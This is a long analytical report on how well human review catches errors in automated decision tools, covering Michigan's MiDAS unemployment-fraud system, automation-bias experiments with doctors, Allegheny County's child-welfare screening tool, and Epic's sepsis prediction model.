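Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency came close to the first row of the table. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. MiDAS used written rules to look for fraud that had already happened, so it was not predictive AI, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But the state later rechecked the fraud findings that people had not appealed, which produced error counts for findings made with and without staff involvement.

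Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had about 1,200 staff in August 2012, according to *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (WNMU-FM, 2012). It then laid off 432 people, 177 of them temporary, which left about 800 and saved about $35 million a year (Wyant, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, 2012). Bridge Michigan concludes that the software in essence replaced human beings. Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the people accused, also writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off staff in favour of computerized processes.

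In CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), a state spokesman gave a different reason for the layoffs, which was that the economy had improved. Federal money for running the benefits system falls when unemployment does. Caseloads had halved since 2009, so the agency may have had as much staff time per claim after the layoffs as it had during the recession, but that was still not much. Wyant reports that in August 2012 staff answered fewer than one in ten of over a million calls to the agency's customer service lines.

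The software then created a lot of new work for anyone who might have reviewed its decisions. It went through claims dating back to 2007, and Kohl writes that it decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the two previous decades.

U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020) sets out how a case went through the system:

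1. The software found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If no answer came, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the person chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when they also indicated that they had not meant to mislead anyone.
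4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether someone had intended to deceive the agency, which separates fraud from a mistake. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it arrived long after they had stopped claiming benefits and checking their messages from the agency.

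Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaged over 13 weeks, that total is $500 a week, so she appears to have earned money in the eight weeks for which she told the agency she had no earnings.

### How many findings were wrong

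The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a recheck of 22,427 fraud findings by the agency and the US Department of Labor. Of these, 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state's Auditor General had reported in February 2016 that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the appeal results probably overstate the error rate among all findings.

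*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives the fullest count. The agency rechecked all 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed, involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had also referred to an investigator. That makes about 44,000 false findings, or 70% of those rechecked. Kohl's figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused may be somewhat high, since the number would be nearer 35,000 if the reversals were spread evenly over the people involved.

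An error here means a false finding of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The agency could fairly have asked many of them to repay the benefits, but not to pay a penalty of up to four times that amount as well.

A rough estimate suggests that the agency could have paid for a review of every case with less than a fifth of what the layoffs saved. It had about 67,700 fraud cases over 22 months, including the 4,955 that went to appeal. Assuming an examiner spent four hours on each, the work would have needed about 82 full-time staff. At about $81,000 each, the average saving per layoff, they would have cost $6.6 million a year, or about $180 per case. The state later refunded $20.8 million, or about $470 per false finding. Counting only those refunds, and not bankruptcies or lost homes, review would have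 saved more than it cost if examiners had caught a little over half of the false findings.

### What happened when people reviewed the cases

The 44% reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator is about half the rate for the computer alone. The software may have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so we can't conclude that they removed half the errors. And 44% is still a very high rate of false accusations for decisions that involved a person.

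Investigators often had no real choice. The agency's rules were "logic trees", sequences of questions that each lead to a fixed next step. Staff who decided a case by hand had to apply the same trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to return the questionnaire. In May 2014, for example, an examiner looked at Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud case because her former employer said she had quit voluntarily. She did not answer the questionnaire. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud, based on her failure to reply, and charged her $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty.

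Cahoo and four others sued FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency and managed the project. The companies argued that the five could not show an injury because MiDAS had not decided their cases entirely on its own. The judge rejected the argument because the agency had applied its logic trees to all five, whether or not a person took part. In another plaintiff's case, an agency witness credited an examiner with the fraud findings, but the system's log marked the decisions "batch", its label for an automatic step, and showed them going through within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

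The vendor did not mislead the agency, however. The agency wrote the logic trees itself, and CSG had advised it not to rely on automated decisions alone. CSG wanted the software to recommend a decision and an examiner to review it. Its proposal would still have discouraged disagreement, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they departed from the recommendation. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. Many of the later fraud findings were false, so that reluctance looks like good judgement.

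The director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). Since then, only trained staff have made these decisions. A settlement described in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) made the change binding.

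Better review needed new rules as well as more staff time. Halfway through the recheck of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) listed the reasons for the agency's reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had originally averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. An examiner told to average wages would have made the same error however long the review took. Another 15% were reversed because staff had reached the claimant and learned something new. More time can correct that kind of error.

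David Blanchard, a lawyer for some of the people accused, told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards continued after people took over from the software. Judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. That figure covers every kind of decision, so it does not show how accurate the new fraud findings were. The agency also points out that hearings often bring out facts it did not have.

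### What the errors cost the agency

For the first year or so, false findings brought the agency money. Kohl reports that its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within a year of the launch. Only about 7% of the cases went to appeal. The agency had sent many notices to old addresses, and some people learned of the accusation only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

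Even so, the appeals put a heavy load on the judges. The backlog, which included disputes unrelated to fraud, reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Government Technology reports that faulty data from the old computer system had caused errors and that judges mentioned the problem in many of their decisions, so the appeals also gave the agency a warning.

Most of the cost to the state came much later. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, in addition to the $20.8 million in refunds. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. Together the two sums are slightly more than one year's savings from the layoffs, although much of that saving was federal money. The officials in charge did not have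 to pay Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the two remaining supervisors were immune because they had not broken any clearly established law. The court also noted that the plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money.

Press coverage, pressure from the US Department of Labor and warnings from the agency's staff all came before the large payments. So the threat of compensation probably did not bring back human review, though it may make the next agency more careful.

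### Staffing after adoption

Michigan cut staff before it automated its fraud decisions, then had to put people back on the work. In 2017 it also set up a new investigations division. The recheck alone would have taken more than 31,000 hours at half an hour per case. The state is now replacing MiDAS. According to the Michigan Chamber's *Michigan unemployment system replacement coming Feb. 23, what employers need to know* (2026), the new system's tax functions were due in February 2026 and its benefit functions later.

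It is much less clear whether buyers of predictive tools usually cut staff. Kapoor and Narayanan give no staffing figures for any of the cases in *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*. The automation rates that prior authorization companies advertise do not settle the question either, because they measure requests, not jobs. An insurer whose software approves 90% of requests could dismiss most of its reviewers, or keep them all and give each remaining request ten times as long. Finding out which it had done would require the insurer's own figures for how many reviewers it employs and how many cases each decides.

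## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A buyer that keeps enough staff for careful review still needs them to recognise wrong outputs. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. A software fault in a Pennsylvania child-welfare office also provided a test during real work.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool too much, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the tool raised no alert.

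### Why wrong outputs are hard to spot

In her classic paper on industrial control, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to watch over the machine. Automation also takes away the practice that keeps the operator skilled. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applies her argument to public agencies and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is probably true of the score itself, though not of clerical mistakes such as a misfiled arrest record.

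If the tool is good, its errors are also rare. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case will, on average, see one error every two hours if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and one every ten hours if it is wrong 1% of the time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of people supervising AI agents in a biology laboratory, points out that a highly reliable system can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent.

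Rare errors also make overrides risky. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, human review reduces errors only when the share of errors reviewers correct is more than 19 times the share of correct outputs they overturn. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those errors but overturns a tenth of the 950 correct outputs leaves 20 old errors and adds 95 new ones, for a total of 115, more than twice as many as the tool made alone. If the tool is wrong in a third of cases, the first share only has to be more than twice the second. Overrides are therefore most likely to help when the tool is poor, which is also when the buyer has the least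 reason to use it.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing care does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving it, a reviewer who checks only refusals can wrongly overturn many of them and still do more good than harm.

To do better, a reviewer needs information that the tool lacked or got wrong, and time to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on software. Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right, and in many jobs they rarely do. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but a parole board that keeps someone in prison never finds out whether that person would have reoffended, so it can't learn which high scores to distrust.

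Finally, an override can be a personal risk, as it is for officers who must justify only their disagreements with COMPAS. Doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether reviewers must answer for all their decisions or only for their disagreements.

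### Doctors given wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

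*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They read each scan with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some scans.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | Brain scans rated clear without AI | Same scans rated clear after a false AI alarm |
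|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI made wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms, the least experienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of them on average, and the most experienced five or six. The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not change how often the most experienced readers rated a scan clear, but each group produced only 30 of these readings.

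The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The ratings had no consequences, and Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. But reviewers may be less alert when they see a wrong suggestion once a week instead of every few minutes.

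In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked the clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

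By these figures, advice would help on average if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased in this way. That is a fair argument for using a good model, but it does little to support the defence that a clinician will catch the errors, because the clinicians did much worse with the biased predictions than with none.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included an unusual number of errors, but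 staff using any tool that sorts people into high and low risk may similarly give the low-risk group less attention than they would without it.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Vendors can fairly say that software did not create this weakness, but a faulty model can affect far more patients than a colleague can, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it.

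### Explanations and training

Regulators hoped that clinicians would catch more errors if they could see how a model had reached its answer. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of an X-ray had most influenced the model. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them. The difference was not statistically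 significant, and the uncertainty range runs from a small harm to an improvement of about 7 points. Heatmaps may help somewhat, but they are very unlikely to offset the full loss of accuracy.

Explanations may not add much to a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the further gain was not significant. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

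A list of the facts behind a risk score might work better than a heatmap, because an officer can compare "12 previous arrests" with the court record. None of these experiments tested that.

Training does not reliably solve the problem. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

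### The fault in Allegheny County's tool

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which hotline reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records, including previous contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services, to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. Workers see the highest score for any child in the family for either outcome. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

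For a time, a software fault made some of these scores wrong. Live database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records, so the calculation could omit a parent's history. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers had seen and the action the workers had taken. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the launch and 17 months after. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

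The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but they chose differently afterward. Of the calls that a correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after.

But workers did not follow the score blindly, especially when it understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later investigations support their judgement. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been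 too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They were more likely to reject a mandatory mark when it was a mistake, closing 43% of those calls without an investigation, compared with 34% of all calls marked as mandatory. But they still investigated the other 57% of the calls marked by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

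Workers could correct for the fault because they had information that the score lacked. They had heard the call, and they could check the county's records, which still had the correct values for facts the software had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, though a retrospective study can't separate the effects.

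The result is weaker evidence of whether people can recognise a bad forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if the software had miscalculated it, and their corrected score was also only a prediction. A worker who read the full record and largely ignored the displayed score would often have agreed with the corrected one without suspecting an error. This is useful protection against faulty data, but the records would have helped the worker much less if a correctly calculated score had been wrong about a family.

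The workers also do not seem to have noticed that the tool itself was faulty. They limited the damage in individual cases, but the fault went on producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that this display could also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

### Good advice that people ignore

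Reviewers who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both drew partly on the same facts. A revision dated August 2026 still reports these results.

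The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain complaint have pneumonia, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of pneumonia at about 31%. If the model predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow, its prediction adds no information and the chance is still 31%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will count the shadow twice and arrive at 64%.

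Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, each case should usually go to either a person or the software, and rarely to a person assisted by the software. This conflicts with some vendors' claim that a professional should consider every score and then decide. It is more consistent with Humata's division of work between software and clinicians.

Breast screening in Sweden is an encouraging exception. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two people without it, which is the standard method. With AI, the reading workload fell by 44% and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without). The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never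 have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial shows that a buyer can save a lot of staff time without a measured loss of safety. But Sweden started with two readings per woman, so a 44% cut in readings still left about 1.1 each. An agency that starts with one overworked reviewer per case has much less to cut.

The type of output may also matter. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific place that a person can quickly inspect, such as a spot on a scan. Checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He cites a trial of 50 physicians working through difficult cases, in which those with access to GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez's explanation is plausible but untested.

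### Applying the results to forecasts about people

Most of these experiments involved images or other diagnostic tasks, so applying them to forecasts about rearrest or child neglect requires an inference. Further tests can usually settle whether a patient with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but nobody can check in advance whether a person will be rearrested. This should make a risk score harder to check than a mark on a scan, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

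But forecasting may also lead reviewers to trust a tool too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks such as predicting sales or students' grades. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool to recommend employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Judges also often depart from risk scores.

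The clinical studies show that professionals find it hard to tell good advice from bad, though not that officials will accept every score. There is little reason to expect this to be easier when the outcome lies in the future and the reviewer may never learn it.

### Loss of skill

People who stop practising a task may become worse at checking a machine that does it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI that highlights suspicious growths in real time clearly helps while it is on. In one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

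Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and some in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Two members of the team said in The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall this large within months is surprising, and there may be other explanations. The researchers did not assign colonoscopies to AI at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. Sánchez found no other direct study of skill loss among doctors and treated this one as an early signal.

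If the effect is real, results like Allegheny's could fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well as those who had learned to read the records without it. A buyer that cuts staff after adopting a tool may lose the experienced workers first, and those who remain will get less practice at deciding cases without the tool.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

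Governments have nevertheless made human review one of their main safeguards. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that staff must be free to depart from the output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely, though they suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and have the power to disagree with the output.

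Green first concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides usually make decisions worse. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He also cites a study in which London police believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

The evidence supports this as a general warning about human review, but not as a rule without exceptions. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's workers overrode many errors, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The Swedish trial, completed after his survey, shows that people and software can do better together in at least one setting.

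Green's finding about overrides also reveals a problem with some guidance from European and British regulators, which warns that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with an algorithm too often. An agency could meet this standard by encouraging staff to disagree more often, but if the tool is accurate, most of those extra disagreements would be mistakes. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm so poor that staff must override it regularly.

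Green also concludes that requiring human oversight makes faulty tools look legitimate. Officials can promote an algorithm as more accurate than their staff, then point to the staff's oversight when critics object. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting jobseekers but also called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief agreed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, this shifts responsibility away from the people who chose the tool, and would do so even if the review worked.

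In these examples, officials and vendors use human review to defend the tools. Green studied policy documents, not purchasing decisions, so we can't conclude that the agencies would have rejected the tools without that defence. The promise of review probably made some of these purchases easier to justify, but nobody has measured how often it changed the decision to buy.

### Conditions for review that works

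A second source of information helps only if the reviewer can use it to change the decision. Allegheny's workers could read the family's records themselves and had permission to act on what they found. Toronto's beach staff and Michigan's examiners lacked that permission.

Reviewers also seem to do better if they make a preliminary judgement before seeing the output, a design Green lists among the more promising. Even then, the output can reassure them too easily. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their first assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

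Disagreeing should not be much harder for the reviewer than agreeing. A small hurdle may be tolerable, since Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory marks and still rejected about a third of them. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They studied AI agents, but the advice applies equally to people reviewing risk scores.

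Someone also has to look for errors across many cases. A call worker who corrects one score can't tell that the same fault affects hundreds of others, and a doctor who sees patients one at a time can't judge a model's overall error rate. This work needs its own staff time, which a buyer should include when calculating savings.

Comparing how often reviewers reject wrong outputs with how often they reject correct ones is a better test of a buyer's review than the override rate. If the two rates are the same, the review adds nothing, even if staff reject one output in ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this kind of comparison only because a fault had produced scores they knew were wrong.

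## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Allegheny County's call workers had to make a decision on every call anyway, and the score gave them one more piece of information. A sepsis alert instead prompts a nurse or doctor to examine a patient they may not have been worried about, so each alert adds a task that the hospital has to find time for.

Hospitals accept this work because sepsis kills quickly. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to federal figures in Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. For years many hospitals screened for it with SIRS, a set of inflammation criteria that women in labour can also meet. Federal agencies also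 judge hospitals on sepsis, so managers have another reason to want a better warning.

### How Epic's model produces an alert

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. Its sepsis model was built into that software, so a hospital could switch it on without connecting a separate product. Epic built the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

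The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights its inputs and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the model had about 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

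### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at that hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays (7%). Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that a coin toss would score.

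At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. Doctors did much better without it, treating about two-thirds of the sepsis patients in time, which meant giving antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours of it. The model flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients they treated late.

For every 1,000 hospital stays, these figures mean:

- 66 patients develop sepsis.
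- The model flags 181 patients. Of these, 22 develop sepsis and 159 do not, so its positive predictive value is 12%.
- It misses 44 patients with sepsis, although about 27 of them get timely antibiotics anyway.
- Only 5 of the 22 correct alerts concern patients whom doctors treated late.

If a nurse spends 10 minutes on each flagged patient and ignores repeat alerts, the reviews take 30 hours per 1,000 stays. That is 83 minutes for each true case, and more than six hours for each patient whom doctors treated late.

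Six hours may be reasonable. At $40 an hour, it costs about $250, so if the alert saved one in a hundred of these patients, each life saved would cost about $25,000. A sepsis tool with a false alarm rate of 88% could therefore still be worth using, as long as staff respond to the alerts and treat patients sooner as a result.

Both conditions are doubtful. A patient's score can cross the threshold many times. Staff who responded every time would have had to make 109 evaluations to find each case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation. At 10 minutes each, those evaluations would take about 18 hours. Nurses also have other patients, and they may stop responding after enough false alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the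 algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

### Data leakage

An alert can also be correct but come too late to help. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model receives the order as an input, raises the score and sends an alert at 10:20. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes in advance, but the doctor was already treating the patient. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict.

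In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time excluding more of its later predictions. The strictest test used only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis).

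| Predictions included | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

On the strictest test, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so the alerts were almost no help in identifying who had sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

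Leakage does not explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no orders from doctors, and its AUC dropped from 0.60 to 0.51 on the same test. Early in a stay the record contains less information, so any model will do worse. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* overstates the problem slightly when it treats antibiotics as proof that someone has already diagnosed sepsis. Doctors give antibiotics for many infections, so an order shows only that they suspect an infection.

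Epic had also trained its model on a different definition of sepsis, which used billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not useful to hospitals or patients.

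### Epic's defence

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team looking for as many cases as possible. It said in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses better. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and still missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Epic acknowledged that catching more patients would "require extra work from the health system".

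Epic's comparison with older alerts is more persuasive. Barey said that Epic's model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS and found about 10% more of the patients with sepsis. These are the company's own figures, but if they hold elsewhere, a hospital that replaced SIRS with the model would have had fewer alerts to answer. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* claims that false alarms increased the workload, but this is true only for a hospital that had no alerts before, or had more accurate ones.

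The best-known part of the defence is that hospital workflows give the tools their purpose. This argument comes from Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), written by two of the company's clinicians. It names two health systems, Prisma and North Oaks, where sepsis mortality had fallen.

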